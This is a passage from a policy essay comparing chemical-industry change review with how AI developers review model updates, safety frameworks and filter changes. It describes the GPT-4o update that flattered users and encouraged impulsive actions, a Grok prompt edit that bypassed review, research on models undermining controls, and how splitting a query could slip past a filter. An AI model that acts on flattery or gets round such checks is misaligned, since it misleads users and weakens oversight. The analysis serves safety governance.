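Either signal would look harmless if engineers tested it alone, but the two together reward flattery. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, so it had a chance to notice the problem. It used four main checks:

| Check | What it examined | What it showed in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of test questions | Generally good results |
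| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Nothing about sycophancy, which they did not measure |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users preferred the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The testers' unease was the clearest warning. Staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this was yet part of the launch process. The company had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had measured well. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

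The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data engineers had just used to train the model. A model trained on users' approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, and testing it on more users would not have fixed that.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Sunday edit was an emergency change to a live system, and OpenAI does not say what review it had.

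The company then announced several new controls:

- Problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch even if nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good.
- The launch process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who agree to try them and give feedback.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
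- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

The last of these corrects OpenAI's mistake of not announcing the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. OpenAI later concluded that no launch is really small. The first control matters more because it lets OpenAI stop a launch over a reviewer's doubts, though OpenAI still decides how much weight to give them.

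### The edit to Grok's system prompt

Three weeks after the GPT-4o update went through a review that missed the problem, a change at Elon Musk's company xAI bypassed review altogether. xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on the social network X. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt for those replies. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat quotes, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. Grok began telling users about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, often when they had asked about something else.

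xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes. The company's explanation, in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), was that this process "was circumvented in this incident". An edit of this kind is easy to make without anyone noticing. It needs no training run, and anybody with permission to change the live prompt can do it in minutes.

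The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for an incident in February. The company therefore had good reason to know by May that its review could be bypassed.

xAI reversed the edit and promised three new controls. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. Only the added checks can stop a bad edit before it takes effect. Publication may help outsiders find one sooner, but xAI did not promise to wait for their comments.

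These controls also do little to prevent a harmful edit that the company itself approves. The Decoder reports that xAI later had to reverse other prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses.

### Who can revise a safety framework

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). All three frameworks were voluntary.

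Under the revision clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. The trust can therefore object to a revision but cannot veto it under this clause, and the public may not see it until the day it takes effect.

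Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed revisions and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has internal councils approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. The change log and Anthropic's page of updates show that revisions have both relaxed and tightened the rules:

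- October 2024: Anthropic had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work.
- May 2025: The company narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the risks at that level of capability did not depend much on such people stealing a model. It first put the standard into effect the same month.
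- April 2026: The trust gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.
- July 2026: Anthropic no longer had to show completely unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

The first two revisions relaxed a requirement at about the time it became inconvenient. They may still have been right, since a deadline can be too short, but a firm can move limits it set itself more easily than an outsider could. To Anthropic's credit, anyone can check this history, including the missed deadline, on its website.

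The policy also covers changes to the safeguards on existing models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that describes the dangers of its models and its measures against them. It commits either to keep its practice consistent with the report or to record noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The company could therefore change a filter and not disclose it until several months later.

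Specialists inside Anthropic draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the trust normally see the report after that decision, but they must approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on recent changes to the policy and on the review before staff start using a new model.

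Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only in limited cases, mainly when a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board's in future. It also commissions an outside compliance check about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were sound. The CSB similarly complained that refinery rules let a firm complete a review without controlling the hazard.

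### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

The most disputed revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy had previously defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

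The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now mostly in the second group, and the company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards.

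Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision:

- The old thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
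- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The policy also argues, more generally, that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

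The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, after the revision, many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from AI companies were worthless. Semafor described the change as a dropped pledge. It quoted a board member who favoured flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

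Part of this dispute is about what Anthropic had promised. Earlier versions of the policy allowed the company to revise it and said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. On that reading, Anthropic used a power it had always reserved. But anyone who relied on the promise to pause would have expected it to hold even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic revised the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected the safeguards to become very hard to meet. The critics seem right that the old commitment held only as long as Anthropic chose not to revise it.

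Anthropic did later hold back models without a binding commitment to do so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy had stated explicitly since April that it was free to pause in any circumstances. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current, so the pause appears to rest on a management decision rather than a new rule, and the company could presumably end it the same way.

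### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need the state's approval, and the public can read the justification only after the company has decided. The law is stricter about following the framework than about changing it. A developer that breaks its own published rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, much as an offshore operator in Britain can commit an offence by ignoring the procedures in its safety case.

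Anthropic handles these legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The 30-day rule therefore seems to apply to the compliance framework, and Anthropic might be able to revise the Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the rule. It still published its reasons when it revised the policy in February.

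SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer makes the first judgement about whether an update qualifies, as a chemical plant does about whether a change is a replacement in kind.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further on both kinds of change. Signing the code is voluntary, but it can help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must record what changed and why each time it revises its framework. It must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the revised framework within five business days of confirming the revision.

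For changes to a model, the code comes closer to requiring a review. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier case that the risks were acceptable, it must repeat its full risk assessment and update its report to the AI Office before making the changed model available. Unlike an offshore operator making a material change, the company does not have to wait for the office to accept the report. The code is concerned with large-scale risks, so a minor edit to a prompt might not require this review.

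New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which also requires frontier developers to publish a framework. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, and limit the speed of AI development. The proposal is so far only his outline, but he describes Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards following it voluntarily, which the company hopes "to formalize over time".

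### Outsiders inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff, and so check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. They could also find a change that nobody put through review, which an outsider who sees only the finished model would probably miss.

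On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

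METR can assess a change and report on it but cannot stop it. Under the policy, Anthropic's executives decide on each release. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, cannot stop a change either, and Anthropic states that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, so Accenture will have a large commercial interest in the arrangement, as an offshore verifier has in its contract.

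OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two have published details of their work:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, testing and use inside the company.
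- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. An outside check of this kind might have noticed in 2025 that none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

The assessors can publish their conclusions, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also secured the right to disclose the limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers should be able to tell whether a favourable report was based on full access. Like METR at Anthropic, the assessors advise and report but cannot block a launch.

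OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may well satisfy a weaker commitment that OpenAI made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement between AI companies and the US government.

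Anthropic, which also signed the accord, says the companies pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge does not by itself give an auditor the power to stop a change to a model or a framework.

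## Whether firm-internal change review would suit AI developers

Under this proposal, each AI developer would keep a written procedure for reviewing every change that could affect safety before making it. The developer would approve its own changes without waiting for a regulator, but the law would require it to have a procedure and follow it, as paragraph (l) of OSHA's standard requires of chemical firms.

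Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply it to AI, drawing on a 2003 article by Coglianese and David Lazer. The government requires a firm to plan how it will find and control its risks, but leaves most of the plan's contents to the firm. According to Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, the government also keeps the power to oversee whether the firm manages itself adequately. A firm that reviews its own changes without government oversight is therefore not under management-based regulation.

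### What the chemical procedure relies on

A change form is of little use alone. In a chemical plant, it relies on seven other things, which AI developers have to varying degrees:

| Precondition | In a chemical plant | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Documented baseline | Process safety information | Partial |
| Recognisable unit of change | Anything except a replacement in kind | Partial |
| Tested hazard methods | HAZOP and similar studies | Partial |
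| Standards written outside the firm | Engineering codes for pipes and relief valves | Mostly absent |
| Legal duty the firm cannot repeal | Paragraph (l) | Partial |
| Workers exposed to the hazard and entitled to take part | Operators, especially under California's refinery rule | Mostly absent |
| Inspection and accident investigation | OSHA and the CSB | Inspection partial, investigation absent |

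A developer's baseline is better than a refinery's in one respect. The developer can store an exact copy of a model's weights, system prompt and filter settings and restore it later, whereas a refinery cannot restore a corroded pipe that way. But the copy does not show a reviewer how the model will behave. The developer relies on test results for that, and these cover only the situations somebody thought to test and soon go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly.

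Most deliberate edits to a model or filter leave a computer record, so they are easier to recognise than a change in how refinery operators use a valve. Other changes are less obvious. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists new users, new tools and updates to supporting software among the changes that need analysis. Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together, as the GPT-4o update showed.

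What counts as a change may become harder to define. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers are working on models that learn continually, whose weights would change all the time. Reviewers could not examine each new set of weights beforehand, so they would have to approve the method of learning and set limits on what it may alter.

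Someone reviewing a change to an AI system has few outside standards to consult. A refinery engineer can look up how to size a relief valve, but there is no accepted figure for how many dangerous requests a filter may let through. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Standards for internal controls could improve a company's reviews without settling how safe a model has to be.

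The legal duty is partial. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks, and signing the EU's code of practice is optional.

Refinery operators have a personal reason to object to a dangerous change, because they work next to the equipment. An engineer who loosens a filter on an AI model is in no more danger from the change than anyone else. AI developers' staff also seem to lack the legal right to join a change review that refinery workers have in California. Staff may still care a great deal about safety, but the company decides how much weight to give their objections.

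Some developers have given outside evaluators access, but only by invitation. No public body appears to investigate AI accidents as the CSB investigates chemical ones. Most of what outsiders know about the GPT-4o update and the edit to Grok's prompt comes from the companies' own accounts. At Geismar, by contrast, investigators obtained the change form and saw that its dates were later than the start-up.

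### Whether hazard methods carry over

Several writers have tried to apply industrial safety methods to AI, with mixed conclusions. *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering*, an Alignment Forum post, discusses management of change by name and suggests asking how a larger model's behaviour might differ and whether new training data contain hazards that the old data did not. These are sensible questions, but AI reviewers have no equivalent of the physics that a HAZOP team can often use to answer its own. The post also expresses doubt that tools for bounded engineering problems will help much with powerful AI agents.

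*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts an established hazard analysis method to the development and use of AI systems. It identifies three difficulties: the systems are opaque, their capabilities are uncertain and their outputs are complex. Its guideline for working with these difficulties is useful, but it does not have decades of accident experience behind it as HAZOP does.

A former ExxonMobil risk assessor makes a similar comparison in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). MIRI is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, and the essay gives its author's own views. Safety engineers in industry usually have years or decades of data and detailed models of cause and effect, while AI developers have benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

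The most thorough objection is in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Engineers building a device that has to work the first time start by specifying exactly what it should do in every situation that matters, then build models to predict its performance and run tests to check those predictions. The author, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

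The author concludes that researchers still have to find some way to apply these practices, because they are the minimum for getting a new system right the first time. In the comments, a reader suggested starting with high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model handle certain hacking requests correctly 99.99% of the time. The author replied that a system that is reliable under test conditions can still fail in new ones.

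This objection has less force against a change review than against a claim that a model is safe. A reviewer only has to judge whether the new version is more dangerous than the old one, and can run both on the same tests. But finding that the new version is no worse is not very reassuring if nobody has shown that the old one was safe.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a related weakness in research on safety cases for AI. In much of it, the case for releasing a model is that developers could not find a problem with it at that point. They argue that aerospace systems are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision. Williams' late form at Geismar was an example, and an AI developer could easily produce a similar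 document.

### Loosening a misuse filter

Suppose a chatbot has a filter that scores each biology question from 0 to 1 for danger and blocks anything above 0.5. Teachers and researchers complain that it refuses harmless questions, so an engineer proposes raising the threshold to 0.7. In this invented case, the filter handles a million such questions a day, and 100 of them are dangerous:

| Each day | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
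|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions blocked | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous questions let through | 5 | 10 |

The change would remove three-quarters of the false refusals but double the number of dangerous questions that get through. Paragraph (l) would require the developer to address five matters before making the change. The developer could address two with evidence and two by making a decision, but could only partly address safety, the most important of the five.

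**Technical basis.** The developer has good evidence here, because it can count complaints and read a sample of blocked questions to confirm that most were harmless. Reviewers should also ask whether a more accurate filter would solve the problem without a higher threshold.

**Effect on safety.** *RADE* (2026), a paper on deploying language models safely, recommends running successive versions on the same set of requests and measuring

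*drift = requests with a changed outcome / all requests*

If the test set resembled a day's traffic, 15,005 outcomes in a million would change, a drift of 1.5%. The paper treats drift as a guide to which requests need inspection, not as a measure of harm. Only 5 of the 15,005 are dangerous, so a reviewer who read 200 of them at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one. The developer therefore also needs a test set of only dangerous questions. If 50 in 1,000 get past the old filter and 100 past the new one, reviewers have solid evidence that the new filter is weaker.

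Real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through rises from

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%*

to

*1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 65%*

The true figures could be higher, because attackers learn from refusals, or lower, if the company bans them quickly.

The tests cannot show how many attackers there are or what they would do with the answers. A real developer would not know that there were 100 dangerous questions a day, because it cannot directly count the ones its filter fails to recognise. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, which people notice in normal operation, from hidden ones, which they may discover only in an emergency. A false refusal is evident because the user can complain at once, whereas a missed attack is usually hidden. Reviewers will therefore see far more evidence for loosening the filter than against it.

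**Operating procedures.** Reviewers can work out which procedures need to change if they trace what else depends on the filter. Suppose another team investigates any account with five blocked questions in a week. Under the old threshold, an attacker who split a dangerous question into parts that each scored 0.6 could trigger an investigation. Under the new one, every part gets through and nobody investigates. The investigations depended on the filter, much as the reboilers at Geismar depended on a relief valve elsewhere. The team could instead investigate accounts with several scores above 0.5, whether or not the filter blocked the questions.

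**Time period.** The developer can choose a 30-day trial, but a month with no known failures is weak evidence that the change is safe when failures are hidden. Ending the approval whenever the model behind the filter changes would be better, because an answer that is of little use to an attacker today may be much more useful when a stronger model writes it. At Torrance, managers reused an old permission without checking whether conditions had changed, and an AI developer could make the same mistake.

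The developer can easily name someone to authorise the change, but that person will have no outside standard for deciding whether ten missed questions a day are acceptable. Paragraph (l) would allow either decision.

### A rule the firm can rewrite

Suppose the developer has promised in its safety framework that its filter will stop at least 95% of dangerous test questions. The new threshold would break that promise, so reviewers should refuse it. But the developer could revise the framework to promise only "strong protection", and the same change would then comply.

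The main difference from a chemical plant is that an AI developer can usually revise its framework with the approval of its own leaders. A refinery can rewrite its own change procedure, but every version has to satisfy paragraph (l), which the refinery cannot amend. Californian refiners who wanted a narrower definition of a major change spent seven years on lawsuits, negotiations and hearings, and got it into only one of the state's two rules. The difference is one of degree, because refineries also set many of their own operating limits, though outside engineering standards restrict how far they can go.

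*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. It found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI "substantially accelerating" research, such as by doubling its pace, relative to 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped both the doubling and the dates, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

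The 75% figure overstates the trend because it excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all the changes weakened a commitment. Zhu also counts changes without weighing their importance, and some commitments may have been justifiably weakened because they were unworkable.

The way developers reported the changes is harder to defend. In their own accounts, they failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes. The share was higher for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%). If mentioning the general kind of change is enough, the overall share falls to 30%. These figures are approximate, because language models did much of the coding and no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently. They also exclude revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every alteration.

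Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to the framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, because a general justification can leave out individual changes. The list would reveal a weakening but would not prevent it. For internal review to bind a developer as it binds a refinery, the law would have to set a minimum duty to review changes, and the developer could not be allowed to revise that duty. The developer would also have to put changes to the framework through that review.

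### The case for leaving approval with the firm

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too fast, for regulators to write detailed rules for them. Regulators also tend to know less about a system than its developer does. OSHA gave much the same reason for its flexible rule in 1992. Coglianese and Crum cite studies finding that toxic air pollution fell in states that made firms plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness fell after food producers had to plan for safety.

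Those results are encouraging, but they concern harms that officials can measure, such as pollution and illness. Much of the harm from a loosened filter would be hidden, so a bad plan might go unnoticed for far longer. Coglianese and Crum reply, in effect, that if harms are hard to specify, regulators cannot write good detailed rules either, and requiring firms to look for them may be the only practical option. This is a good argument for requiring internal review, but it does not show that internal review is enough.

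Speed is another reason to leave approval with the firm. Offshore operators in Britain normally submit a material change to the regulator three months before making it. If an AI developer released a model every two months and faced the same wait, its next model would be ready before the regulator had accepted the last. Delay can also be dangerous. It would have been foolish, for example, to make OpenAI wait for permission before its Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt. This justifies a quick route for changes that add protection, but raising the filter's threshold reduces protection. False refusals hinder teachers and researchers, but the problem does not get more dangerous while the company waits.

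The firm's own engineers are also likely to understand a filter better than an official would, and a regulator without the right skills might accept nearly everything. Brundage and colleagues agree that society should not rely entirely on governments for this expertise, but they also distrust companies "checking their own homework" and propose independent auditors with deep access to confidential information. Staff at METR and Apollo Research already do such work, so some outsiders have the skills, though there may be too few to review every major change.

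### The case against

The manager who approves the filter change knows that users may prefer a rival chatbot that refuses less. American refineries compete too, but the law requires each of them to review changes. Anthropic partly blamed competitors' behaviour when it loosened its commitments in February 2026. This is a reason to require change review by law rather than leave it to each company's policy. A law would remove only some of the competitive pressure, because a manager could carry out the review and still approve a risky change. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that, without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions".

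A bad change at a chemical plant usually harms the firm's own staff and equipment. If an AI developer loosens a filter and this helps somebody make a weapon, the victims may be strangers, and the developer's equipment will be unharmed. The contrast is not absolute, since the Flixborough explosion also damaged many homes, and a developer could face lawsuits and lose customers. But an attack might be hard to trace to one filter decision, and the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

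According to the former ExxonMobil engineer, mature industries do much more detailed assessments when an accident could poison a nearby city, and they do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety with enough confidence. As of December 2025, the engineer knew of no major AI developer that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. Without such an estimate, outsiders cannot judge whether a company's reviewers accept too much risk on their behalf.

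Developers would also decide which of their changes affect safety. An engineer might record the higher threshold as an improvement to customer service. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to repeat its risk assessments when, for example, "components are significantly modified". The commitment refers to pre-defined thresholds, but the company still has to decide what counts as significant.

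Outside approval does not solve this problem, because British offshore operators also decide first whether a change is material. An automatic trigger would help more. The developer could set its systems to reject any filter threshold edit submitted without a review number, however the engineer described the edit. This is easier than at a refinery, where a fitter can alter a pipe without touching a computer.

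### Versions with some outside control

A developer could approve most changes itself but wait for a regulator to accept material ones, as offshore operators do. "Material" is difficult to define. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about government agencies' use of AI, proposes extra procedure for any update that changes outcomes by more than a threshold set in advance. If that threshold were 5% of all outcomes, the filter change would fall below it, at 1.5%, even though it doubles the number of dangerous questions that get through. The threshold should therefore apply separately to dangerous failures. Revisions to the safety framework should also count as material, or a developer could avoid needing the regulator's acceptance by rewriting the definition of "material".

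A change can also reduce the safety margin without crossing a limit. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, a newsletter article about AI in chemical plants, describes a hypothetical AI controller that learns to run a refinery unit very close to its limits. The controller breaks no rule, but a small upset becomes more likely to cause an accident. Reviewers of an AI model should likewise check both whether a change crosses a limit and how close it brings the model to one.

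American medical device regulation offers a way to reduce the delay. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration's framework for AI medical software centres on a plan that specifies which changes the maker expects to make and how it will keep the software safe and effective. Under a similar plan for the filter, a regulator might agree that the developer could set the threshold anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, provided that no more than 6% of dangerous test questions got through. The developer could then make changes within those limits at once, but a threshold of 0.7 would need the regulator's acceptance.

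This seems the most promising form of outside approval because it reserves the regulator's time for unusual changes. The regulator would still need to be able to judge the range. Somebody other than the developer would also have to keep the test questions secret, so that engineers could not tune the filter to pass them.

California's refinery model would avoid waiting for a regulator but make certain analyses compulsory. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends something similar, with targeted tests for minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system when a change affects its core behaviour or exposure to hazards. For the filter, a team could work down a list of controls from the most effective:

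1. Train the model in a way that limits its dangerous knowledge, an approach Feakins and colleagues mention.
2. Keep the strict filter for the public and loosen it only for researchers whose identity the company has checked.
3. Loosen the filter for everyone and have staff watch for suspicious accounts.

The second option might remove many of the false refusals without making the filter weaker for every attacker. A team that compared only the two thresholds would miss that option. But managers could still choose the third option unless the law limited their grounds for rejecting the team's advice, as California's rule does for refineries.

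Staff participation would be cheaper. Staff who investigate misuse could have the right to join the review and receive a written answer to their objections. OpenAI's testers might have had more influence over the GPT-4o update under such a rule. AI staff could not fully fill the role that refinery workers play, because they do not face the hazard in the same way, and those who own shares gain from the company's growth. Coglianese and Crum point to an anonymous channel for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots. A similar channel could help AI staff who do not want to challenge a manager openly.

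Outside auditors could check the reviews afterwards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and Stan gives the deadline as 31 December.

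Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An auditor could also sample a developer's software edits at random and count how many had no review. Such sampling should be easier than a walk-down of a chemical plant, but it depends on the developer handing over complete records.
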